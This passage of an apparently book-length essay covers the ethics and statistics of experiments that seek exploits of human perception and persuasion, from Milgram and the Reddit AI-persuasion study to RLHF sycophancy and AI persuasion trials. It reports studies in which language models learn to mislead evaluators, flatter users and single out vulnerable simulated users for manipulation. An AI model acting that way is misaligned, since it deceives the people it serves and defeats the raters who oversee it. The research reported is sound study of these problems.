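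If a stimulus's effect makes people want to leave the study, most of those who leave will be people it works on. In a made-up example, a picture strongly affects 20 out of 100 people and hardly affects the other 80, and the strongly affected are much more likely to quit.

| | Strongly affected | Hardly affected | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 80% | 10% | 24% |
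| People who quit | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| People who stay | 5 | 76 | 81 |
| Wrong answers among those who stay | 80% | 10% | 14% |

If the psychologist analyses only complete sessions, she reports that the picture misleads people 14% of the time instead of 24%. If another picture misleads everyone 18% of the time and bothers nobody, the search will prefer it, even though the first picture misleads people more often.

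She can at least work out how wrong the figure might be. The true share is about 12% if the 19 who left would never have been misled, and about 31% if they would have been misled every time. This range includes the rival's 18%, so she can't tell which picture is stronger.

The psychologist would do better to record departures separately than to let the computer treat leaving as an answer. If leaving counts as a success, the search will favor pictures that drive people out of the study, which an ethics board would probably not accept. If it counts as a failure, the search will avoid the strongest pictures. She can invite people to say why they left, but she can't require a reason.

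Consent and screening keep some of the most susceptible people out of the search, though an attacker's audience would include them. If the search might cause dizziness or headaches, an honest consent form will deter people who get migraines, and a careful researcher will screen them out anyway.

### Why higher pay is not a simple answer

A psychologist might offer people more money to stay in a study, but researchers have to seek consent in a way that minimizes the possibility of coercion and undue influence. Coercion involves a threat, while undue influence usually means an offer so attractive that people accept something they would otherwise sensibly refuse. HHS lists economically disadvantaged people among the groups vulnerable to such pressure, and some of the people who answer questions online for $12 an hour are presumably in that group.

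Suppose the 30-minute session pays $6 and the psychologist adds a $100 bonus for finishing. Someone who needs the money and starts to feel dizzy after ten minutes then has a strong reason to stay and not mention it. The data would look complete, but the psychologist could no longer rely on reports of discomfort to know when to stop. The bonus would also tempt people to hide a condition that should exclude them. Screening questions are unreliable even at ordinary rates of pay, as Fazlija and colleagues found with colour-blindness, and a wrong answer about seizures would be more serious.

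Limiting payment seems paternalistic when a study is harmless, such as one that shows people faintly altered photographs of omelettes. A large payment can't lure anyone into harm there, and paying people generously to look at the photographs wrongs nobody. This objection to limits fails when a search's effect is unknown, because nobody can yet say that the search is harmless.

The timing of payment matters as well as the amount. Gaziv and colleagues paid people for all the time they spent, including the recruitment stage. Dujmović and colleagues paid on successful completion, which is normal on Prolific and hardly a problem in a short, harmless task. In a search that might make people ill, payment on completion means that anyone who leaves after 25 minutes is paid nothing. Paying by the minute makes it easier to leave, which protects participants better but probably loses more of the data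 most useful to the search.

### Are the boards worth the trouble?

Critics think ethics review does a lot of damage to research that was never dangerous. The historian Zachary Schrag, in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), argues that US officials extended rules written with medicine in mind to the social sciences, without good evidence that social scientists were hurting people. The physician Simon Whitney, in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), argues that boards hold up valuable studies and give participants little protection. The committee that advises HHS has conceded part of this. It describes the exemption for benign interventions as meant for research where review "is likely to add little additional protections".

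Delay would be especially bad for a search, which has to change its stimuli repeatedly, because researchers normally need the board's agreement before they change an approved protocol. If every new round of pictures counted as a change and each approval took two weeks, twenty rounds would require 40 weeks of review. A researcher might well fix all the pictures in advance instead and give up on learning from the answers. But a board can give a single approval to a procedure for making pictures, so delay is probably not the main reason so many published searches are open-loop.

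Defenders of review point to the Tuskegee study, conducted without it, in which the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades, until 1972, and withheld treatment from them. The scandal led Congress to pass the 1974 law behind the present system of review boards. Critics can fairly answer that this is very different from asking people which picture of an omelette looks more like a cat. But there is also a case for reviewing milder experiments, because a researcher who hopes for a strong effect is badly placed to decide when it has become too strong. HHS bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. This argument applies with more force to a search than to an ordinary experiment, since the search is designed to make the effect stronger.

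Albert and colleagues complain instead that boards see too little of this research and understand too little of what they see. Most work on adversarial examples goes unreviewed because it uses public data sets and seems to involve no people. When boards do review research with large data sets, they tend to focus on privacy, and members often lack the relevant training. Such a board might question the psychologist carefully about how she stores participants' names but never ask what her generator can produce. It could invite an outside expert, but under the rules that person would have no vote.

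For slight changes to ordinary photographs, the critics have the stronger argument, and an exemption is about right. An open-ended search is harder to review, because reviewers can't foresee at the start what it will find, and requiring approval at every round would bring it to a halt. It would make more sense for someone independent to monitor the results as they come in, with the power to stop the study. Many large clinical trials have a committee that does this, but a study that pays 300 people a total of $1,800 is unlikely to have one.

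## Experiments that deceive or distress, and where they must stop

A psychologist who alters photographs of animals can tell her participants roughly what she is doing, even if this puts them a little on guard. Other exploits work only on people who don't know someone is trying to influence them, and some work by causing fear, pain or illness. Researchers may study these, but they have to tell participants about any deception afterwards and stop a distressing experiment early.

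### When researchers may mislead people

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code lets psychologists deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no workable method would avoid it. It forbids deceiving people about research that psychologists can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data. The APA is revising the code, and its convention programme *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a discussion of the current draft for August 2026.

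The Common Rule restricts deception in the harmless behavioural experiments it exempts. In the Social Security Administration's version, a study that misleads people about its nature or purpose is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be misled. The committee that advises HHS gives the example of restaurant customers who agree to fill in a survey after their meal. The researchers tell them that some aspects of the study will stay hidden until the end, but don't tell them that it compares bills with and without a suggested service charge.

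A study without this agreement needs approval from a review board, which can allow incomplete consent if the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done otherwise. Universities can add their own rules. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, for instance, restricts deception to minimal-risk studies.

Experimental economists are much stricter about deception. Wilson (2014), in *The meaning of deceive*, explains that their reason is practical rather than moral. They pay participants according to their decisions and want them to respond to the money rather than to "suspected manipulation". Many laboratories also recruit from the same pool of students, so one researcher's lie could make the students distrust other researchers' instructions.

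Economics journals enforce the field's ban on deception informally by almost never publishing papers that use explicit deception, according to *Experimental Economics’ Inconsistent Ban* (2015). The paper criticizes economists for tolerating misleading omissions, which could damage trust in the same way. For example, an experimenter might let players assume that they meet a new partner in every round when some will meet the same person twice.

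### Participants who can be misled only once

A participant comparing altered photographs can supply a hundred usable trials in a session. Experiments with deceptive persuasive messages yield fewer per person, because participants who learn that one message was a test can't judge the next in the same frame of mind, and they may have guessed the purpose before anyone explained it.

Suppose each person supplies one naive trial, meaning one answer given without suspecting the study's aim. Detecting a bias of 10 percentage points takes about 196 trials, so testing 100 versions of a message would take 19,600 people. If each person could judge all 100 versions, 196 people would be enough. The wages for 19,600 people are affordable, at about $19,600 for five minutes each at $12 an hour, but finding that many people who have not heard about the study is harder.

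Debriefed participants may tell future ones what the study is about. Oklahoma State University therefore lets its board consider delaying the debriefing when a study runs for days or weeks. If a share q of new participants already know and the message has no effect on them, then

observed effect = (1 − q) × effect on naive people

The arithmetic is the same as for lapses of attention, so if one participant in five knows, the experimenter needs 56% more trials. In a closed-loop search, q will probably rise as people hear about the experiment. The best versions would then be tested on the most suspicious people, just as they are tested on the most tired people in a long session.

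Delayed debriefing avoids the leak, but the first participants go on believing something false until the last ones have finished. In a search with many rounds, that could take months.

### What warnings and suspicion do to the results

Warning people does not always protect them. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments in which researchers told thousands of online workers in advance that they would be speaking with an AI. The chatbots still moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. But knowing that you are talking to a machine is different from knowing what it is meant to do. In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn pooled experiments on explicit warnings of persuasion and found that a warning generally made people more resistant once they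 had heard the message.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) compared hidden and open persuasion. The 3,160 participants each used one of three chatbots for eight weeks. One covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two were unmodified, but participants using one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation afterward. The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much.

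If the groups were equal in size, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The hidden persuasion may therefore have had no effect. This counts against the idea that bans on covert persuasion keep researchers from finding a very powerful exploit, at least for chatbots and economic policy. It doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument, because the open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the chatbot had to wait for an opening to make the hidden arguments.

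Evidence is mixed on the economists' worry that deception affects later experiments. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants, told them so and then invited people back for another study. The deception affected who returned and, to some extent, how they behaved. Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson ran a similar test in a social-psychology laboratory in 2012. Deceived participants came to believe that deception was more common, but they behaved no differently in later experiments.

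Deception may affect a search more by changing who returns than by changing how participants behave. If the people who most resent being fooled stay away, the participants in later rounds will be those who mind least, and the results may not hold for anyone else.

### Milgram's 450 volts and Burger's 150

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s involved deception and distress. Each volunteer believed he was helping with a study of memory. Each time a man in the next room gave a wrong answer, the volunteer had to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Milgram recorded the last switch each volunteer pressed.

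In the study Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men (65%) gave what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. In a later version, volunteers heard recorded protests that grew louder as the voltage rose, with the first demand to be let out at 150 volts, and 26 of 40 again went to the end. Many volunteers sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three in the first study had uncontrollable fits of laughter. *Research Ethics*, a textbook chapter from the Gureckis Lab, calls the work one of the most important results in psychology but notes that it caused severe psychological stress.

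Nobody could repeat Milgram's experiment under standard 8.07, because the distress is now predictable. In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger ended the session once the participant had decided whether to continue after 150 volts. He chose that point because in a later version of Milgram's experiment, 33 of the 40 men continued past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the highest voltage.

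Burger also had clinical psychologists interview the volunteers, and they turned away more than a third as possibly vulnerable. He told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50, and told them within seconds of the end that nobody had received a shock. In the main condition, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts. In Milgram's version, 82.5% continued, but with 40 people in each group the difference could easily be chance.

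The share who would have gone to the end is

P(reach 450) = P(pass 150) × P(reach 450 | pass 150)

Burger measured only the first factor. If the second was still 79%, as in Milgram's day, about 55% of his participants would have reached 450 volts (0.70 × 0.79). Without that assumption, his data are consistent with any figure from 0 to 70%. Both factors are also uncertain because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 82% for the first factor (28 of 40) and about 62% to 89% for the second (26 of 33).

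There is good evidence that 150 volts is an informative place to stop. Dominic Packer re-examined eight of Milgram's studies in 2008 and found that people who refused to continue were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the man first asked to be released. A French television documentary broadcast in 2010 staged a fake game show with the same kind of task, and about four in five contestants went to the maximum. That fits Burger's assumption about the rest of the scale, although the host and studio audience put pressure on the contestants that a laboratory would not.

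Alan Elms, who had assisted Milgram, called Burger's version "obedience lite". He thought that stopping so early removed most of the conflict that had made the original worth studying. In another of Milgram's experiments, the volunteer worked alongside two accomplices, one of whom refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers then went to 450 volts. If that experiment had stopped at 150 volts, it would have ended before the refusals could have much effect, and researchers might have concluded that other people's example hardly matters.

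In Burger's second condition, an accomplice refused to go past 90 volts and the participant took over. Of 30 people, 19 (63%) were ready to continue past 150 volts, which is not reliably fewer than the 70% in his first condition. One person's refusal may make no difference, or it might have made some people stop at 200 volts. Burger could not find out because he ended the experiment at 150.

Suspicion complicates even the uncut data. When Milgram asked his volunteers afterwards, about four in five said they had believed, or probably believed, that the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his records in 2020 and found that the volunteers who believed the man was in pain were more likely to refuse. The 65% who obeyed may therefore include some who did so because they had seen through the deception, in which case the rate among those it fooled was lower. But some volunteers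 may have claimed afterwards that they had never believed it, to excuse having obeyed.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Milgram's volunteers had at least agreed to be in an experiment. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had experimented on the forum's users without asking them. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers' accounts posted more than a thousand AI-written comments.

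The researchers posted some comments as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also tailored some arguments to the person who had posted. According to their draft paper, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, one language model guessed that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another used the guesses in its reply.

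Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, but that these researchers had not asked and were manipulating people rather than observing them.

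The researchers had approached an ethics committee. It called the study "exceptionally" challenging and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, according to a university spokesperson quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database. The committee's assessments are not legally binding. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, say the researchers later switched from the arguments the committee had seen, which appealed to people's values, to personalised ones without consulting it again.

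The university investigated the moderators' complaint and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It said it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist, told Horizons that participants must hear about the risks even when they are low.

Reddit banned the accounts and said it was sending the university and the researchers formal legal demands. The researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to a university statement quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

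The draft, which still circulates, claims that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, judging by the awards users give to arguments that persuade them. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* objects that the study did not control for bots, trolls, deleted posts or how the award system works. Users might also give an award out of politeness or sympathy, particularly to someone who claims to be a rape victim. The figure is therefore weak evidence, and because the paper was never peer reviewed, its authors have not had to answer these objections.

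The moderators opposed publication, arguing in a statement quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* that it would encourage others to intrude in the same way. Withholding the study is a reasonable deterrent, but it also means that the users were misled for a result that hardly anyone can rely on.

A less intrusive method was available. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's users. This method is open-loop, so it cannot show how the people who wrote the posts would have reacted.

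### Raising the strength in small steps

Researchers who study fear, disgust or pain usually begin with something mild. Many who need emotional pictures use the International Affective Picture System, a collection that earlier volunteers have rated for how pleasant and how arousing each picture is. Experimenters can use these ratings to tell an ethics board how strong the pictures are and to start with the gentler ones. Someone still has to watch the participant. Athabasca University's research-ethics pages recommend watching for signs of distress and reminding people that they are free to leave. They also suggest studying people who are already under stress, such as patients in a dentist's waiting room, instead of causing more stress.

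A stopping rule sets the point at which the experiment ends even if the participant would carry on. In a common test of pain tolerance, people hold one hand in ice-cold water for as long as they can, and the experimenter ends the test after a fixed time, say five minutes. For anyone who lasts that long, the experimenter knows only that their limit is at least five minutes. Statisticians call this censoring:

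recorded value = the smaller of the true value and the stopping limit

Censoring matters little when few people reach the limit. If 30 out of 100 participants last the full five minutes, the true average is unknown, but the median is still exact. Censoring is a much bigger problem for a search. Suppose an experimenter looks for the most distressing picture and stops whenever someone's distress reaches 7 on a scale of 10. The weak pictures get different scores, so the search can improve on them. Once it has several pictures that take nearly everyone to 7, the experimenter can't tell which of them would have reached 10.

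### Seizures from a cartoon

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of the children's cartoon *Pokémon* that included a few seconds of rapid flashing. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital. Many had suffered epileptic seizures, and most of those had no history of epilepsy.

No experiment of ordinary size would have been likely to find this. Photosensitive epilepsy affects roughly one person in 4,000, and it is commoner among children and teenagers. The chance that a sample of 300 people includes nobody with the condition is

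(1 − 1/4,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 93%

An experimenter would need about 12,000 people for a 95% chance of including even one. The broadcast reached millions of people in one evening, and nobody had asked them to take part in a test.

Clinicians can study the condition with far fewer people because they start with patients who may have it. They show the patient brief series of flashes under controlled conditions while recording brain waves with an EEG. In susceptible people, the flashes can produce a characteristic burst of abnormal brain waves called the photoparoxysmal response. The clinician stops the flashes as soon as this response appears, normally before a seizure can develop. The test measures which flashes the patient is sensitive to, and the patient usually feels little or nothing.

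After a television advertisement triggered seizures in 1993, British regulators issued limits on flashing images. Japanese broadcasters adopted similar guidelines in 1998, and the International Telecommunication Union later published recommendations for broadcasters generally. Broadly, the British rules allow flashing that occurs no more than three times in any second or fills no more than a quarter of the screen. Broadcasters can use software to check programmes against such limits instead of testing them on viewers.

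### Inferring the severe effect from the mild one

In each of these cases, experimenters are allowed to study the effect only up to a certain strength, and evidence about stronger effects has to come from other sources.

| Effect | What experimenters may observe today | Where evidence of the stronger effect comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Willingness to pass 150 volts | Milgram's studies and a television show |
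| Pain from cold water | Tolerance up to a fixed time | Statistical models of the people who reach the limit |
| Flashing light | An abnormal brain-wave response | Accidents such as the 1997 broadcast |
| Covert persuasion | Changes of opinion in people who joined a study | Field experiments without consent, such as the one on Reddit |

The early response can be a poor predictor of the severe one, even when the two are obviously related. In 1993, Robert Gregory and colleagues reported on more than 13,000 healthy young men tested as possible Royal Air Force aircrew. About 0.5% had epilepsy-like discharges on the EEG, often in response to flashing light. The team later heard from 43 of the men with these discharges, and only one had developed epilepsy. A safety limit based on the abnormal response is therefore cautious, but counting the people who show that response would greatly overstate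 how many a flashing image would harm.

In medicine, drugs have even improved an early measure of patients' risk while making them more likely to die. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs on patients whose irregular beats they had suppressed. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

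A search makes this kind of error more likely because it selects the stimulus with the most extreme early response. If early and severe responses both follow a bell curve across stimuli and have a correlation of 0.5, a stimulus three standard deviations above average on the early response will be, on average, only 1.5 standard deviations above average on the severe one. The most harmful stimulus may have produced only a fairly ordinary response by the time the experiment stops.

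Still, researchers often don't need to know what happens past the stopping point. Someone setting a limit for television needs to know which flashes are safe, and can learn that from abnormal brain waves without causing a seizure. If those brain waves also appear in people who would never have had a seizure, the limit is only stricter than necessary. Japanese broadcasters have kept showing cartoons since 1998 without another incident on the scale of the one in 1997, although nobody has searched for the most dangerous flicker possible.

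Researchers have also used this endpoint to test treatments, by giving photosensitive patients a single dose of a new drug and measuring whether the abnormal response shrinks. Levetiracetam and brivaracetam both reduced the response in small groups of patients, and both later reduced seizures in large trials.

This works for flashing light because clinicians have seen enough seizures, in hospitals and by accident, to know which brain waves tend to precede them. Similarly, Burger could defend stopping at 150 volts because Milgram had already recorded what people did after that point. A newly discovered exploit would have no such history. An experimenter who stopped at the first sign of discomfort would protect the participants properly, but would have no data to judge whether the next step would cause a headache or a seizure.

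## What has been found where budgets were larger or review did not apply

A company that tests a new design on its own customers usually doesn't have to pay for the trials or get an ethics board's approval. Developers of language models have bought human ratings in bulk, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has helped to run persuasion experiments on tens of thousands of people. If cost and review are the only obstacles to finding strong exploits, these larger searches should have found some.

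### Tests on unpaid users

In an A/B test, a company shows version A of a page to one random group of visitors and version B to another, then compares how many people in each group click, buy or come back. If B does better, everyone gets it, and the next test starts from B. This is a closed-loop search, because users' behaviour determines which version the company keeps. Most users don't know that a test is running.

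With free trials, a company can detect effects that no psychologist could afford to look for. Suppose that 5% of visitors buy something and a new button would raise this to 5.05%. Writing p for the buying rate and Δ for the increase, the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / Δ²

which comes to about 3 million. A large website can get that many visitors in days.

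Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, wrote with colleagues in 2014 that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, ran thousands of experiments a year and that most failed. The successful ones improved key measures by 0.1% to 1.0%. In 2017, Kohavi and Stefan Thomke described an exception, a small change to the headlines of Bing's advertisements that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. The idea had sat on a list for months because nobody thought it important.

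These figures are weak evidence that people are hard to influence, because Bing's designers had already made the obvious improvements and the tests measured what was left. A/B tests also try few of the possible inputs. They compare only versions that somebody thought worth building, and a few thousand comparisons a year is fewer than an attack on a neural network may use for one picture.

### Facebook and the emotional posts

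For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed several hundred thousand users fewer of their friends' emotional posts, reducing positive posts for some users and negative posts for others. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, which Kramer described as roughly one fewer emotional word per thousand.

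An experimenter needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups to detect a difference of d standard deviations between them, or some 39,000 per group for an effect of 0.02. With 40 people per group, the effect would have to be about thirty times larger to be detected. Here the huge sample made it possible to detect a real effect that was too small to matter much to any one user. Even this result may overstate the effect on mood, because software only counted words, and somebody who writes "happy" less often isn't necessarily sadder.

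In this experiment, Facebook compared a few fixed ways of removing some posts from the feed and did not use the results to search for a more upsetting one.

The trouble came from the looser limit on consent. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but journalists found that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Hancock's university, Cornell, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the study, since Facebook had run it and the Cornell researchers saw only the results. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out, while noting that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule. Defenders replied that Facebook already chose which posts people saw, and that the risk was small enough for a board to have approved the study without full consent.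 They were probably right about the risk, but that was a reason to ask a board, and Facebook's users would have had no say even if a board had approved the study.

### Designs that steer customers

Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered about 2,000 American adults a dubious identity-protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free period.

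In the control group, people could accept or decline straight away, and 11.3% accepted. A mild design labelled acceptance as "recommended" and made people who wanted to decline click through further options and give a reason. With this design, 25.8% accepted. An aggressive design added a confusingly worded question and screens about identity theft that people could not skip immediately, and 41.9% accepted.

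About 33 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise as large as that from 11.3% to 41.9%, so the researchers did not need an unusual budget. Instead of running a search, they borrowed designs already common on commercial websites, where companies had had years to find out what worked. A university can confirm a strong exploit cheaply when somebody else has already paid to discover it.

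Some people presumably accepted because declining had become tedious, not because they misperceived anything. But a second experiment tested individual tricks, and trick questions and putting the important facts in small print were among the most effective. These do make people misread what they are agreeing to, though anyone who looks carefully can see the text.

### Training a language model on approval

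Developers of language models run a different kind of search when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly with the reward model, which serves as a surrogate for the raters.

The developers want good answers, but raters can only reward answers that look good to them. If raters reliably make some mistake, training can lead the model to exploit it without anyone intending this.

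*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such mistake, the rewarding of answers that endorse a user's false belief. In the usual mathematical description, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward model's score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model gives flattering and plain answers equally often, and raters pick the flattering one 52% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the flattering answer scores higher by ln(52/48), or about 0.08. The trained model then flatters 52% of the time with β = 1 and 83% of the time with β = 20.

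Training can therefore turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the model. Users will then see far more flattery, even though the raters are no easier to please than before.

### Did raters approve more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on paid evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. The freelancers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

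After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. Where the model was wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs. In that version of the story task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, more often than if they had guessed at random.

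The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument, and the trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the training. It found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text, and that the reward model did not see the stories at all. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the story task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on people.

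This objection seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it matters less for the finding about people, who did accept more of the wrong answers. Someone searching for convincing falsehoods might well set up the training this way on purpose, so that persuasion is the only way to get a high score.

Such a search might also single out the people who are vulnerable to it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, this is evidence of what the optimisation can do if such people exist. An average over all users would barely show the manipulation.

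### How much people reward flattery

Later studies measured whether people prefer a flattering model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies 9% higher in quality than other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

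Real users show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found that people favoured validating answers only somewhat on average, with many ties. The preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so part of the apparent weakness for flattery is a reasonable liking for having correct views confirmed. Training on these preferences can still amplify the part that is not reasonable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training on human preferences increased sycophancy, while training in reasoning made models more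 resistant to it.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including the use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

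Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, completed the release on 25 April, and began to withdraw the model three days later.

Neither cost nor outside review limited this search. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The A/B test detected the flattery's effect but counted it as a success, because people approved of answers that were bad for some of them. OpenAI did not say how many people took part in the test or how strongly they preferred the new model, so outsiders can't tell whether the preference was closer to 51% or 80%.

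### Persuasion with 77,000 participants

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, came much closer to a deliberate search. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Three review bodies approved the work and everyone gave consent, so only the budget was unusual. There were about 91,000 conversations, lasting nine minutes on average. Paying participants $12 an hour for that time alone would cost about $164,000.

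Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations with new participants, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one to send.

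Choosing replies in this way added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models. One small open model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9. The search was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, yet its gain for open models was about the same as that from a sentence or two telling the model to use facts and evidence, which added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think that a version that can choose between persuasion strategies could do better.

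The team also tested personalisation by giving the models details such as a participant's age, politics and stated reasons. This never added more than 1 point. They estimated that the best combination of everything would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. The average across the conditions they tested was 9.4 points.

The models persuaded people by making many factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The search mostly found that people change their minds when they hear many apparent reasons to, which is reasonable if the reasons are true.

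### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

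The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders was reliably better than the models. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly help the debaters. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Its usual replies were 294 words long, compared with 54 for a debater, and arrived in less than a second.

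People mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied. This weakness looks more like an exploit than anything else in the two studies, because a fast writer can use it to mislead people without their noticing.

The team also asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, professional fundraisers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3p, which is a big difference but over very small sums.

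Few of these changes lasted. When 2,782 people rated the political statements again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Explanations for wrong answers

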